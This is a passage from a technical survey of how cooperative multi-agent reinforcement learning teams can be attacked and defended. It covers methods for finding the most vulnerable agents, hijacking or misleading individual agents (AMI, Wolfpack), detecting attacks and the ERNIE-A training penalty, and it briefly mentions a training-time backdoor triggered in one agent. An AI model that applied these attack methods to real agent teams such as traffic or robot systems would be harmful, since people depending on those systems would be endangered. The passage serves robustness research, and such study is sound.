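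The drawback is that the computation doubles with each added agent. Twenty agents can form about a million groups, and Mahjoub and colleagues needed roughly two hours to compute the values for a single time step. Heuillet and colleagues reduce the work by drawing groups at random and playing one episode with the agent in the group and one without it. With $M$ draws for each of $n$ agents, this takes $2Mn$ episodes. For five agents and $M = 1{,}000$, the 10,000 episodes took about ten hours on a desktop processor. In a test with three equally fast predators chasing one prey, the estimates came within about 5 per cent of the exact values.

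The three predators had the same speed and training settings, but their values showed that some contributed much more than others, a difference not visible in the team reward. In Harvest, one of six agents had a value near zero and wandered around the map without picking apples. When Heuillet and colleagues removed it, the team still earned about 450.

### What averages hide

Suppose a team's reward is

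$$R = 0.7\,c_1 + 0.1\,c_2 + 0.1\,c_3 + 0.1\,c_4$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if agent $i$ works and 0 if it fails. A second team has four weights of 0.25. Both teams earn 1 when nothing fails.

| Loss of reward | Weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Weights 0.25 each |
|---|---|---|
| One random failure, on average | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Worst single failure | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Two random failures, on average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
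| Worst pair of failures | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A test that breaks agents at random and reports the mean can't distinguish these teams, however often it runs. In this example the Shapley values equal the weights, so the largest value reveals the problem. Their average doesn't, because Shapley values always add up to what the full team earns beyond an empty one. For four agents and a total of 1, the average is 0.25 however unequal the values are.

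Even the full list of Shapley values can mislead, because each one is an average over groups. The team with two agents on each task and the team with equal weights both have four values of 1/4. The equal-weight team loses 1/4 of its total value after one failure and 1/2 after any two. The team with two agents per task loses nothing after one failure, but it loses everything if both agents on the same task fail.

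Averaging over time causes the same problem. If light 4 has an influence of 40 during two hours of rush traffic and none for the rest of the day, its daily average is 3.3, which understates the harm an attacker could do by waiting for rush hour.

### Why groups are harder than individuals

The difference between a group's effect and the effects of its members has a formula in Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their critic estimates a safety cost, so higher values are worse. If $\Delta_{\text{joint}}$ is the change when every agent in a compromised group $M$ changes its action, and $\Delta_i$ is the change when only agent $i$ does, the *coupling* is

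$$\Delta_{\text{coupling}} = \Delta_{\text{joint}} - \sum_{i \in M} \Delta_i$$

The same subtraction works for losses of reward. If two agents share a task, and the team loses no reward when either fails alone but loses 1 when both fail, their coupling is 1. Coupling can also be negative. If two lights control the same road and jamming either one reduces reward by 40, jamming both may reduce it by only 40, which gives a coupling of −40.

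For attacks that slightly alter what the compromised agents observe, Zhu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the added safety cost. The limit is proportional to the size of the alteration and to the square of the number of compromised agents, so doubling the number of compromised agents quadruples it. Actual harm may grow more slowly than the limit.

Because of coupling, ranking agents individually does not reliably identify the worst group, and checking every group soon becomes impossible. There are 10 ways to choose 1 agent out of 10, about 4.4 billion to choose 8 out of 64, and about $10^{119}$ to choose 200 out of 400.

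### Early searches in small teams

The first search methods dealt with small teams. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes two of them. ARTS (2020) repeatedly drew random groups to act as attackers, while GMA-FGSM (2023) sorted agents by their features and chose victims by their contribution to the total reward.

Zhou and Liu's RTCA method, also from 2023, searches for the critical agents and their worst actions at the same time, and starts a new search at every time step. It begins with 400 random candidates, each a list of victims and the actions they should take. It makes each new candidate by adding half the difference between two candidates to a third. The new candidate replaces an old one if the critic gives it a lower team value. After the search, the attack slightly alters the victims' observations to make them choose the harmful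 actions.

In a battle with two types of unit, a QMIX team normally won 90 per cent of the time. RTCA reduced this to 32 per cent by attacking one agent per step, while the best rival attack on randomly chosen agents reduced it to 61 per cent. With a team of eight identical marines, RTCA did less damage than one of its rivals, as the team won 84 per cent of its battles under RTCA and 77 per cent under the rival. Zhou and Liu suggest that several marines may be critical at once, so a random choice often hits one. RTCA's advantage also shrank as the number of agents attacked grew, and a rival did slightly more damage when six or all eight agents in a team of eight were attacked.

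Each of these win rates comes from only 32 battles. The rival attacks also chose the victims' actions in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of finding the right agents.

### Vulnerable Agent Identification

*Vulnerable Agent Identification*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, extends the search to hundreds of agents. Its method, VAI for short, addresses a problem with two levels:

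$$\min_{K \subseteq N,\; |K| = k} \;\; \min_{\hat{\pi}} \; J(\hat{\pi}, \pi)$$

The upper level chooses a group $K$ of $k$ agents at the start of an episode. The lower level finds the most harmful policy $\hat{\pi}$ for that group, while the other agents keep the usual policy $\pi$. The levels depend on each other, because measuring how much harm a group can do requires training an attacker for it. Training for one group of 8 out of 64 agents took about 1.4 hours, so trying every such group in turn would take about 700,000 years.

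The upper level would be hard even if the lower level took no computation. The paper proves that it is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The proof uses maximum coverage, a problem already known to be NP-hard, in which the goal is to choose $k$ of many overlapping sets so that together they cover the most items. It constructs a team in which each agent stands for one set, an agent's failure disables every item in its set, and the team earns a point for each item that still works. Finding the worst $k$ failures then means solving the maximum coverage problem.

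The puzzle is difficult because different failures can block the same roads. Suppose the failure of light A blocks roads 1 to 4, the failure of B blocks roads 1, 2 and 5, and the failure of C blocks roads 3, 4 and 6. A is the worst single failure, but the worst pair is B and C, which block all six roads. A paired with either B or C blocks only five. The proof shows that the puzzle is this hard for some teams, but it may be much easier for a particular team.

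### Estimating worst-case loss from normal play

VAI estimates the damage from recordings of normal play, without training an attacker for every group or accessing the team's networks. For each agent, it learns a value $V_i(s_i, \mu, \varepsilon_i, \xi)$, where $s_i$ is the agent's own state and $\mu$ summarises the states of the whole team (the mean-field approximation). As before, $\varepsilon_i$ runs from 0 for a healthy agent to 1 for a fully compromised one, and $\xi$ is the compromised share of the team.

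Values normally follow the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state. VAI subtracts a penalty at every step:

$$V_i = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r + \gamma V_i'\right] - (\varepsilon_i + \xi + \varepsilon_i \xi)\,\lVert Q_i \rVert$$

$V_i'$ is the value at the next step, $Q_i$ lists the values of the agent's possible actions in normal play, and $\lVert Q_i \rVert$ measures how large those values are, for instance as the sum of their absolute values. $\varepsilon_i$ limits how far an attacker can shift the agent's action probabilities, and $\xi$ limits how far it can shift the team's average action. The penalty is the largest loss these shifts could cause, with one term for the agent's own failure, one for its teammates' failures and one for the combination.

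With 8 of 64 agents compromised, $\xi$ is 0.125. The multiplier is 0.125 for a healthy agent and 1 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 1.25 for a compromised one. If $\lVert Q_i \rVert$ stays at 2 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the penalties over a long run add up to 2.5 for the healthy agent and 25 for the compromised one.

The penalty can be too pessimistic. If all of an agent's actions have the same value, an attacker gains nothing by changing which one the agent takes, yet the penalty is still large when that value is large. VAI may therefore flag agents that have high expected returns even if their choices hardly matter.

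VAI uses these values to build a group one agent at a time, scoring each addition by how much it lowers the team's average estimated value. The greedy version tries every remaining agent and keeps the one that causes the largest drop, which takes less than a second for 144 agents. The other version trains a selector by reinforcement learning, so that it can pick an agent that causes a smaller drop now if this leads to a larger total drop later.

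Neither version can recognise every dangerous combination, because the estimate includes the other compromised agents only as a share. All groups of the same size have the same $\xi$, so a group's estimated loss is a constant plus one score for each member. Ignoring any discounting between picks, the worst group by this estimate is the $k$ agents with the highest scores. This makes the search easy, but the estimate misses overlap and coupling. Two equally placed agents get the same combined score whether they back each other up on one task or work on different ones. The paper proves that its decomposition preserves the best choice, but the proof assumes that the estimated values are the true worst-case values, which they can't be for every team.

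### How well VAI finds vulnerable groups

The experiments use three environments. In Battle, 64 or 144 agents fight an enemy team on a grid. In Taxi, 50 or 100 taxis spread out to match demand in different zones. In Vicsek, a flocking model, 100 or 400 agents follow fixed rules to align with their neighbours. Each environment has six settings, and attackers control between 4 and 72 per cent of the agents. After each method chose its group, the experimenters trained an attack policy for that group and measured the result.

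The better of the two VAI versions did the most damage in 17 of the 18 settings. The table shows five of these settings, with the spread over five runs. Lower scores mean more damage, and scores are comparable only within a row.

| Agents attacked | Random choice | Best other method | VAI, greedy | VAI, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle, 8 of 64 | 298 ± 77 | 295 ± 13 | 288 ± 9 | 282 ± 17 |
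| Battle, 32 of 64 | −153 ± 27 | −198 ± 56 | −214 ± 43 | −930 ± 63 |
| Battle, 18 of 144 | 731 ± 117 | 650 ± 50 | 611 ± 31 | 505 ± 31 |
| Taxi, 16 of 100 | 172 ± 75 | 141 ± 32 | 154 ± 9 | 187 ± 41 |
| Taxi, 36 of 100 | 884 ± 69 | 794 ± 13 | 770 ± 30 | 652 ± 23 |

The gains vary greatly and are clearest in settings such as Battle with 18 attackers and Taxi with 36. With 8 of 64 agents attacked in Battle, VAI improved on random choice by about 6 per cent, well within the spread of the runs. With 200 of 400 agents attacked in Vicsek, the greedy version beat random choice by 39 points, about the same as the spread of 37. VAI was beaten only in Taxi with 16 attackers, where RTCA did best and the learned version of VAI did less damage than random choice. No other setting shows a jump like the one to −930, and nothing in the formula obviously explains it.

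The estimates have stronger support. The predicted values correlated with the rewards under attacks that the experimenters trained and ran, at 0.97 in Battle and 0.91 in Taxi. So despite its crude penalty, VAI was good at telling more damaging groups from less damaging ones in these two environments. The correlations don't show that the predicted amounts are right, or that the search found the worst group.

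VAI takes about an hour to learn its values, once per environment. In Battle, the rest of the procedure took about as long as with random choice, because training the attackers took most of the time. In Vicsek with 200 of 400 agents attacked, the learned version took 9.8 hours, compared with 2 hours for random choice.

Maps of the estimates show that vulnerability depends on position. In Battle, the 64 agents start in a square of eight rows, and the most vulnerable are on the side facing the enemy. In Taxi, the most vulnerable are near the centre of the map, where most requests arrive. The maps may partly reflect VAI's bias towards agents that earn a lot, but Chen and colleagues, using a different method, also found that position mattered among identical marines. Choosing the agents with the most neighbours worked poorly in Battle because those agents stand in the middle of the crowd, away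 from the fighting.

A second pair of maps shows which teammates suffer when one agent turns hostile. In Battle, the hostile agent mainly harms agents in its own row, because it draws allies in the wrong direction and breaks up their joint attacks. In Taxi, it harms the taxis to its left by blocking their way to the busy centre.

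## How one bad agent brings down a team

Suppose four delivery robots each carry ten parcels an hour. If robot 4 breaks down, the team delivers 30 parcels an hour instead of 40. If robot 4 instead drives to the wrong street, and robot 3 has learned to follow it, the team delivers 20. If robot 2 then leaves its round to rescue robot 4, the team delivers 10, so one bad robot has cut deliveries by three quarters.

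A bad agent harms its team in three ways: the team loses the agent's contribution, the agent's actions mislead its teammates, and the teammates divert help to it. Only spare capacity can make up for the lost contribution. The other two losses depend on how the healthy agents have learned to respond to their teammate.

### A StarCraft team with one bad unit

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a QMIX team on 2s3z, a SMAC battle in which two Stalkers (long-range units) and three Zealots (close-combat units) face an identical enemy force. They then interfered with one Stalker while the other four units kept their trained policies.

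In one set of tests they controlled the Stalker's actions directly and played 500 games with each method of choosing them.

| How the Stalker acts | Team reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Lowest-valued action by its own estimate | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Policy trained to lower the team's reward | 9.39 | 0% |

When one Stalker acted randomly for a whole game, the team lost almost every battle. The two sides start equal, so a useless Stalker leaves four units against five, and the side that loses units faster then deals less damage. The reward fell less steeply than the win rate, to just over half its usual level, because SMAC also rewards damage to the enemy. Win rates in evenly matched battles can therefore make a moderate loss of strength look like a total collapse.

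Under the trained harmful policy, the Stalker left its team at once and hid until the others were nearly beaten. It then approached the enemy and usually died. So most of the harm seems to come from the team losing the Stalker's help, although Lin and colleagues sometimes saw it lure teammates away.

Corrupting the Stalker's observations did almost as much damage as controlling its actions. It lowered the team's reward by 10.62, compared with 10.65 for the most effective form of direct control, and the team again lost every game. Each observation consisted of 96 numbers between −1 and 1, and the changes to them totaled 8.3 on average. That is like moving about four of the numbers from one end of their range to the other, so a check on the inputs might well detect the attack.

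To be effective, the attack had to push the Stalker toward particular bad actions. A version that only pushed it away from its preferred action left the team winning 28.7 per cent of its games, far more than when the Stalker acted at random. Many of an agent's other actions are nearly as good as its preferred one. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same battle and learning method, again with one Stalker as the victim. It found large falls in reward and win rate averaged over ten runs, so the weakness is not limited to one trained team.

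### Steering the majority

*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) studies an agent that stays with its teammates and leads them into poor joint behaviour. The method, AMI, is named after the finding in social psychology that a persistent minority can win over a majority. The attacker can't tamper with its teammates' networks or observations. It can influence them only through ordinary actions that they observe and respond to, so an agent that hides can't mislead them for long.

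To learn how to mislead them, the attacker needs a measure of its influence. A common choice is *mutual information*, which is how much one agent's action $A$ helps to predict a teammate's next action $V$:

$$I(A;V) = H(V) - H(V \mid A)$$

$H(V)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about the teammate's action, and $H(V \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the attacker's action is known. Both are conditional on the current state and the other agents' actions.

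This measure captures dependence in both directions, which makes it a poor guide for an attacker. The teammates' policies are fixed and the attacker's is not, so the easiest way for the attacker to reduce $H(V \mid A)$ is to conform to its teammates' behavior. Its actions then predict theirs without changing them. AMI drops $H(V \mid A)$ and keeps only $H(V)$, averaged over the actions the attacker might take.

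For example, suppose a marine is equally likely to choose either of two targets, whatever the attacker does at that moment. The marine's uncertainty is 1 bit whether or not we know the attacker's action, so the mutual information is 0. It is also 0 for a marine that always fires at the right target. $H(V)$ alone distinguishes the two cases, since it is 1 bit for the first marine and 0 for the second. A high $H(V)$ doesn't prove that the attacker caused the uncertainty, but using it as a reward encourages the attacker to create situations in which its teammates are unsure.

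Unsure teammates may still do well, so AMI replaces general uncertainty with specific harmful targets. A second learning program proposes an action for each teammate, chosen so that the actions together would hurt the team most in the long run. The attacker's reward at each step is then

$$r^{\text{AMI}} = r^{\text{attack}} + \lambda \sum_i d_i$$

where $r^{\text{attack}}$ rewards damage to the team, $d_i$ measures how close teammate $i$'s predicted behaviour comes to its target, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this bonus. The second program adapts to what the attacker can achieve. In one battle it proposed definite actions for two easily swayed marines, but for a stubborn one it settled for almost anything other than the best action.

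The simulated tests covered six SMAC battles and six tasks in Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where agents control different joints of one body and earn reward for speed. In every task, one agent was the attacker and its teammates had trained with MAPPO. In ten of the twelve tasks, AMI did more damage than three earlier methods adapted from two-player games.

In one task, six agents each control one joint of a running "half-cheetah". The attacker's score, which is roughly the negative of the team's, rose from −2,310 to −73, so one bad joint cut the team's result by about 97 per cent. Part of this loss is mechanical, because a joint that pushes the wrong way slows the body even if the other joints ignore it. Tests that removed parts of AMI give better evidence of influence. In this task and in one StarCraft battle, removing either the one-way measure or the targets weakened the attack. With the two-way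 measure, the cheetah attacker did less damage than one with no influence bonus.

Some teams resisted every attack. AMI worked well on a simulated swimmer, but all the methods failed on a simulated ant, although the attacker controlled the same number of joints in both. The study suggests this may be because the ant's other agents don't base their actions on what the attacker does. If so, the attacker couldn't mislead them, just as it couldn't mislead an agent following the "use your own eyes" policy in the two-door task. The experiments didn't test this explanation against others, such as the possibility that the attacker's joints hardly affect how the ant moves.

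Replays of a battle between ten marines and eleven enemies show how an attacker can mislead a team. The attacker drew some marines back, so the team arrived in two groups and the first met the whole enemy force alone. The marines also stopped concentrating their fire, which gives enemies more time to shoot. For example, suppose four marines face four enemies that each take four hits to kill, and both sides fire at the same time. If the marines all shoot at one enemy per volley, the enemies fire 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 shots before the last one dies. If each marine picks a different enemy, all four enemies survive until the fourth volley and fire 16 shots. The team takes 60 per cent more fire, even though every marine shoots and hits in every volley.

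AMI also worked on ten small wheeled robots whose task was to gather in one place. The robots and the attacker learned in simulation, and each attack method then had ten trials in a real arena, from matching starting positions. AMI's average score was 5.43 points higher than the best rival's, a statistically significant difference. In some AMI trials, a robot that had already joined the group left it to follow the attacker, which happened under no other method. The journal version (2025) describes the experiment as the first successful attack on a swarm of real robots, though it covered only one simple task.

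### Attacking the agents that help

Good teammates respond when an agent is in trouble. In StarCraft, a medical unit may move to heal it while others shield it. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Lee, Hwang and colleagues, introduces an attack that exploits this response.

Each Wolfpack attack lasts four time steps. In the first, the attack forces one randomly chosen agent to take the action with the lowest team value. In the next three, it does the same to a group of teammates predicted to respond. It selects the teammates whose action values would change most if the team took one learning step to make up for the loss. A separate network predicts when the whole sequence would lower the team value most.

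This selection only approximates which teammates would help, because it doesn't test whether they would come to the first agent's aid. But a replay on the 2s3z map fits the intended explanation. The attack hit one agent at step 6 and its likely helpers at steps 7 to 9, and the remaining units couldn't hold off the enemy.

The table gives the percentage of battles won by unprotected QMIX teams. In the random disturbance, the moments, agents and actions were chosen at random. EGA, the earlier learned attack, uses a set of trained attackers that each disturb one agent at a time. All three attacks had the same number of time steps on a given map, between four and eight per battle.

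| Map and team size | Helpers attacked at once | No attack | Random | EGA | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m (3) | 1 | 99.2 | 69.6 | 66.5 | 31.0 |
| 3s_vs_3z (3) | 1 | 99.2 | 91.4 | 72.4 | 84.4 |
| 2s3z (5) | 2 | 98.0 | 80.4 | 54.0 | 39.8 |
| 8m (8) | 3 | 97.6 | 69.0 | 71.2 | 11.4 |
| 1c3s5z (9) | 4 | 99.1 | 94.8 | 83.0 | 59.2 |
| MMM (10) | 4 | 99.2 | 66.4 | 70.6 | 10.4 |
| Mean | | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |

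Teams trained with VDN and QPLEX, a more flexible relative of QMIX, showed the same pattern, with mean win rates under Wolfpack of 44.1 and 33.1 per cent respectively. Lee, Hwang and colleagues also used the attack to train a defence called WALL.

The comparison favours Wolfpack because it limits the number of time steps attacked but not the number of agents disturbed in each step. On the MMM map, two Wolfpack attacks alter up to 2 × (1 + 3 × 4) = 26 individual actions, while EGA alters at most 8 over the same number of time steps. On the two maps with three units, where both attacks disturb one agent at a time, Wolfpack did far more harm than EGA on 3m but less on 3s_vs_3z.

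The number of agents attacked doesn't explain the whole effect, though. On 8m and MMM, Lee, Hwang and colleagues attacked the same number of additional agents but chose those nearest to the first victim instead of those likely to respond. The attack then did less damage, as it did when it struck at random moments. So the choice of agents and the timing both matter, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the fall to 39.4 per cent comes from disrupting help and how much from disturbing more agents.

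Helping a failing agent can also protect the team, so ignoring it isn't necessarily safer. Zhu and colleagues call this protection "cooperative resistance". They consider a team at the edge of a safety limit, where the healthy agents' actions can still change the safety cost. They prove that for any small harmful change by the compromised agents, the healthy agents have a response that cancels it, to a first approximation. The proof doesn't guarantee that the agents' policies will produce that response. Their attack, MinMax, therefore looks for actions that remain harmful even against the best response within a limited range.

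### Why random faults understate the worst case

The StarCraft results on random faults seem to conflict because the faults lasted for different lengths of time. On the 2s3z map, Lin and colleagues' team won 3.4 per cent of its games when one Stalker acted at random for the whole game. On the same map, the team in the Wolfpack study won 80.4 per cent when the random disturbance was limited to eight steps.

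How much random tests underestimate the worst case also depends on how long the disturbance lasts. When it was permanent, random action caused about 84 per cent of the reward loss caused by the most harmful policy. When it was brief, random action lowered the mean win rate by 20.1 percentage points, only about a third of the 59.3-point drop caused by Wolfpack.

Brief random faults usually miss the moments that matter. Suppose a battle lasts 60 steps, and one particular unit out of five must act correctly at three of them. Eight disturbances at random steps, each affecting one random unit, hit that unit at a critical step in only about 8 per cent of battles. An attacker who knows the unit and the critical steps can succeed every time with a single disturbance. A team tested only with random faults would win 92 per cent of these battles and look robust.

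A weak attack can also make a team look more robust than it is. Standen and colleagues' targeted attacks did damage in settings where previous attacks on communication had no effect. Testing with one strong attack is not enough either, since EGA caused more harm than Wolfpack on 3s_vs_3z. The loss from a learned attack shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but a worse attack may exist.

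Testers can also miss harm if they track only the task reward. The MinMax attack raised safety costs while keeping the reward near its usual level. Similarly, a fleet of vehicles could keep arriving on time while driving dangerously close together.

### What the attacker has to know and control

These attacks assume very different intruders. In the early StarCraft study, the intruder needs one agent's observations, its network (or a good enough copy), and practice against the team. Someone who breaks into one device could plausibly get all of this, since each agent carries its own network after deployment.

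Wolfpack requires much more of the attacker, who must be able to override different agents at successive steps, know the full state and the team's intended actions, and have a value function for the team. The full state and the value function are normally available only during training. The eight-step limit makes the attack useful for testing, but a likely intruder who could override any agent at will would have little reason to stop there. MinMax also needs the full state, along with the agents' policies and a critic for safety costs, but it changes only the observations of a randomly chosen group of agents.

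AMI's assumptions are easier to meet. The attacker controls one agent, can't choose which, and needs no access to the others' networks. The agent could be a car on a shared road or a hijacked drone in a swarm. During training, however, the attacker uses the full state and millions of interactions with the team, whose policies must stay fixed. An attacker with a good simulator and a copy of the team could train this way, but an outsider may have neither.

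AMI is also easy to detect. A detector trained on 100 normal games and 100 games with an older attack recognised AMI with at least 95 per cent accuracy from the third time step in a StarCraft battle and from the twelfth in the cheetah task. Detection doesn't stop the attack, but an early warning could let an operator shut the system down.

More recent papers give the attacker either less access or more. *Constrained Black-box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* criticises earlier studies for assuming access to policy weights or the ability to train substitute policies. Its attacker can only collect and alter the observations of deployed agents, which it does to make them disagree about their surroundings. The attack was effective in tests across 22 environments. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026)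 instead assumes a group of insiders who see the team's planned joint action before replacing their own parts of it.

An attacker may also gain access before deployment. In *BLAST* (2026), the attacker tampers with one agent during training so that it behaves normally until a hidden trigger makes it act against the team. The attack had a high success rate against VDN, QMIX and MAPPO teams and barely changed their normal performance. This could matter for any team with a member from an outside supplier, since ordinary acceptance tests would not reveal the tampering.

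How much these assumptions matter depends on the purpose of the test. Someone estimating the risk of sabotage has to consider whether a real intruder could get the necessary access. A developer looking for weaknesses already has the simulator, the networks and the critic, and can use the strongest attacks available. Accidents require no access. The Stalker that acted at random had no information about its team, yet the team failed to win in 97 per cent of its games.

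## Penalising a team value that hangs on a few actions

One possible defence against bad teammates is to penalise a team during training for depending on any one agent. Bukharin and colleagues take this approach in part of ERNIE, a training framework presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. Most of ERNIE protects agents against false observations, but an extension, ERNIE-A, protects them against teammates that act badly. ERNIE-A penalises the critic if its estimate of the team value would change sharply when a few agents change their actions.

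ERNIE-A assumes that an agent's decisions should not depend too heavily on any small group of teammates. Bukharin and colleagues apply this especially to *homogeneous* agents, which have the same abilities and the same kind of task. They argue that a homogeneous team should have no "coreset agents" that heavily influence what the others do. Four identical traffic lights on a symmetrical block are one example of a homogeneous team. If only one robot in a team has a gripper, the team is not homogeneous, and we can't infer from this assumption that its members should matter equally.

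The premise is about the agents' decisions, but the penalty applies to the team value. In the two-door task, copying agent 1 raises that agent's influence from 1/4 to 1, which raises the penalty. The penalty would rise just as much if nobody copied agent 1 but agent 1 controlled the only bridge into town. It discourages both kinds of influence, even when the task leaves the team no alternative.

### The penalty and its symbols

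For a state $s$ and a joint action $a$, the ERNIE-A penalty is

$$R^A_\omega(s,a) = \max_{a':\,D(a,a') \le K} \big(Q(s,a;\omega) - Q(s,a';\omega)\big)^2, \qquad D(a,a') = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i \neq a'_i]$$

$Q(s,a;\omega)$ is the critic's estimate of the team value, $\omega$ is the critic network's weights, and $a'$ is the alternative joint action. The term $\mathbf{1}[a_i \neq a'_i]$ is 1 if agent $i$ acts differently in the two joint actions and 0 otherwise, so $D$ is the number of agents whose actions differ, called the *Hamming distance*. $K$ is the largest number of agents that may change their actions, and the maximum selects the permitted change that moves the estimate furthest. If the penalty is low everywhere, the team value has *joint-action smoothness*, meaning it changes little when a few agents change their actions.

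Because the formula uses the maximum, it can distinguish teams that look the same on average. With $K = 1$, the penalty is 0.49 for the earlier team with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and 0.0625 for the team with four equal weights.

The formula treats gains and losses alike. If the agents take a joint action worth 10, an alternative worth 18 incurs the same penalty as one worth 2. Early in training, the agents often act at random, so large possible gains from one better choice are common. Penalising these gains does not directly limit the harm a bad agent can do.

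The formula adapts an earlier one for single agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy* (2020), Shen, Li and colleagues penalised the largest squared change in $Q$ when the state changes slightly and the action stays the same. ERNIE-A keeps the state fixed and changes the actions instead.

### What the penalty does to the critic

A critic normally learns by reducing the squared difference between its estimate and a target $y$, which is the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. Bukharin and colleagues write out a combined training loss only for their observation penalty. The same pattern gives this loss for ERNIE-A:

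$$\mathcal{L}(\omega) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(y - Q(s,a;\omega)\big)^2 + \lambda\,R^A_\omega(s,a)\right]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much smoothness counts relative to accuracy. At $\lambda = 0$ the critic learns as usual, and a very large $\lambda$ would push it towards giving every joint action nearly the same value. In the traffic experiments, Bukharin and colleagues chose their penalty weights by grid search, training with several values and keeping the best.

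A small calculation shows how this could change a team's behaviour. Suppose a team can choose between joint actions A and B, which differ in the actions of several agents. A is worth 10, but only 2 if one particular agent slips. B is worth 9.8, or 9.3 after a slip. During training, the slip happens 5 per cent of the time in either case. If the critic can store each value separately and $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at these estimates:

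| | True value | True value after a slip | Critic's estimate | Critic's estimate after a slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint action A | 10 | 2 | 9.68 | 8.14 |
| Joint action B | 9.8 | 9.3 | 9.78 | 9.68 |

The penalty lowers the estimates of joint actions whose value depends on one agent. This gives B a higher estimate than A, so the team chooses B instead of A. The team gets 0.2 less in normal operation but loses far less when the agent makes a mistake.

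It also makes the critic less accurate. The estimate for a slip under A rises from 2 to 8.14, although the slip does as much damage as before. This estimate moves much further than the one for A because training contains few slips to correct it. However large $\lambda$ is, the estimate for A can't fall below 9.6, the average of 10 and 2 weighted by how often each occurs in training. If B were worth only 9.5, no value of $\lambda$ would make the team prefer it. A real critic is a neural network that doesn't store each value separately, so the actual shifts would differ.

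### The greedy search

To compute the penalty exactly, the training program would have to check every joint action within Hamming distance $K$. For 100 agents with ten actions each and $K = 5$, there are about 4.5 trillion. Bukharin and colleagues use a greedy search instead, which changes one agent at a time. The pseudocode in their appendix works as follows:

1. Set $a'$ equal to $a$, the joint action that the agents took.
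2. At the start of each round, copy $a'$ into $a_{temp}$, which holds the most damaging candidate so far.
3. For each agent $i$ and each action $j$ available to it, form a candidate $a_{compare}$ by giving agent $i$ action $j$ in $a'$.
4. If the candidate's value is further from $Q(s,a)$ than the value of $a_{temp}$ is, replace $a_{temp}$ with the candidate.
5. After trying every agent and action, set $a'$ equal to $a_{temp}$.
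6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been $K$ rounds, then use the final $a'$ to compute the penalty.

Each round tries $|A|$ actions for each of $N$ agents, so the search takes on the order of $|A| \times N \times K$ critic evaluations. The example with 100 agents needs 5,000 evaluations, while four traffic lights with two actions each and $K = 1$ need eight. Training repeats the search for every state and joint action to which it applies the penalty.

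In the paper's main text, the search instead goes through all the agents and actions and picks those that produce the $K$ largest changes in $Q$. Read literally, this takes a single pass and ignores how the changes combine, whereas the pseudocode measures each new change on top of the earlier ones. The amount of computation that Bukharin and colleagues give has a factor of $K$, which matches the pseudocode. The two versions are identical when $K = 1$.

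Both can miss the worst group. Suppose three agents have two actions each, and their current joint action has a value of 10.

| Agents that change their action | Team value | Squared change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 2.25 |
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 25 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 and 3 | −5 | 225 |

With $K = 1$, the penalty is 64, from agent 1. With $K = 2$, the greedy search keeps agent 1's change and looks for a second one. Adding agent 2 reduces the squared change to 25, while adding agent 3 raises it to 81, so the search picks agent 3 and gives a penalty of 81. The correct penalty is 225, from agents 2 and 3, but the search can't reach that pair because it has already kept agent 1.

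The single-pass version also picks agents 1 and 3 here, because they have the largest individual effects. If changing agents 1 and 2 together produced −1 instead of 5, the pseudocode would give a squared change of 121, while the single-pass version would still pick agents 1 and 3 and give 81.

Agents 2 and 3 back each other up, and this kind of coupling also makes a team's most vulnerable groups hard to find. When the greedy search misses such a pair, the penalty is too low, so training discourages the dependence less than the exact penalty would. At $K = 1$, which Bukharin and colleagues found sufficient, the search is exact, but the penalty does not account for backups.

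### Continuous actions

Some agents choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to turn a motor, so a program can't try every alternative. For these agents, Bukharin and colleagues suggest replacing the count $D$ with a distance that changes smoothly, such as the Euclidean distance between two joint actions. The search then uses *projected gradient ascent*, which repeatedly moves $a'$ in the direction that increases the squared change in $Q$ fastest and pulls $a'$ back to the boundary whenever it goes beyond the permitted distance. The search has to start slightly away from $a$, because the gradient of the squared change is zero at $a$.

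This substitution changes what the penalty measures. A Euclidean limit of 1 allows one agent to change its action by 1, or 100 agents to change theirs by 0.1 each. Suppose that one team's value depends only on agent 1's action and rises by 10 for each unit of it, while another team's value rises by 1 for each unit of any of 100 agents' actions. The largest permitted change in value is 10 for both teams, so both have a penalty of 100, even though only the first relies on a single agent. If only one agent could change its action, by at most 1, the penalties would be 100 and 1. A continuous version would therefore still need to limit how many agents may change their actions in order to discourage dependence on a few.

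### From the critic to the traffic lights

The penalty smooths a critic that the agents no longer use after training. In Bukharin and colleagues' traffic experiments, it could affect the lights' behaviour only through the base algorithm, QCOMBO. Zhang, Yang and Zha designed QCOMBO for homogeneous traffic lights in *Integrating independent and centralized multi-agent reinforcement learning for traffic signal network optimization* (2019). Each light has an individual value $Q_n(o_n, a_n)$ for keeping its current phase and another for switching, and it takes the action with the higher value. All the lights share one network, which also receives the light's number as an input.

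QCOMBO trains with three losses. One teaches each light to predict its own future reward, and another teaches the global critic to predict the team's. The remaining loss links the two kinds of value:

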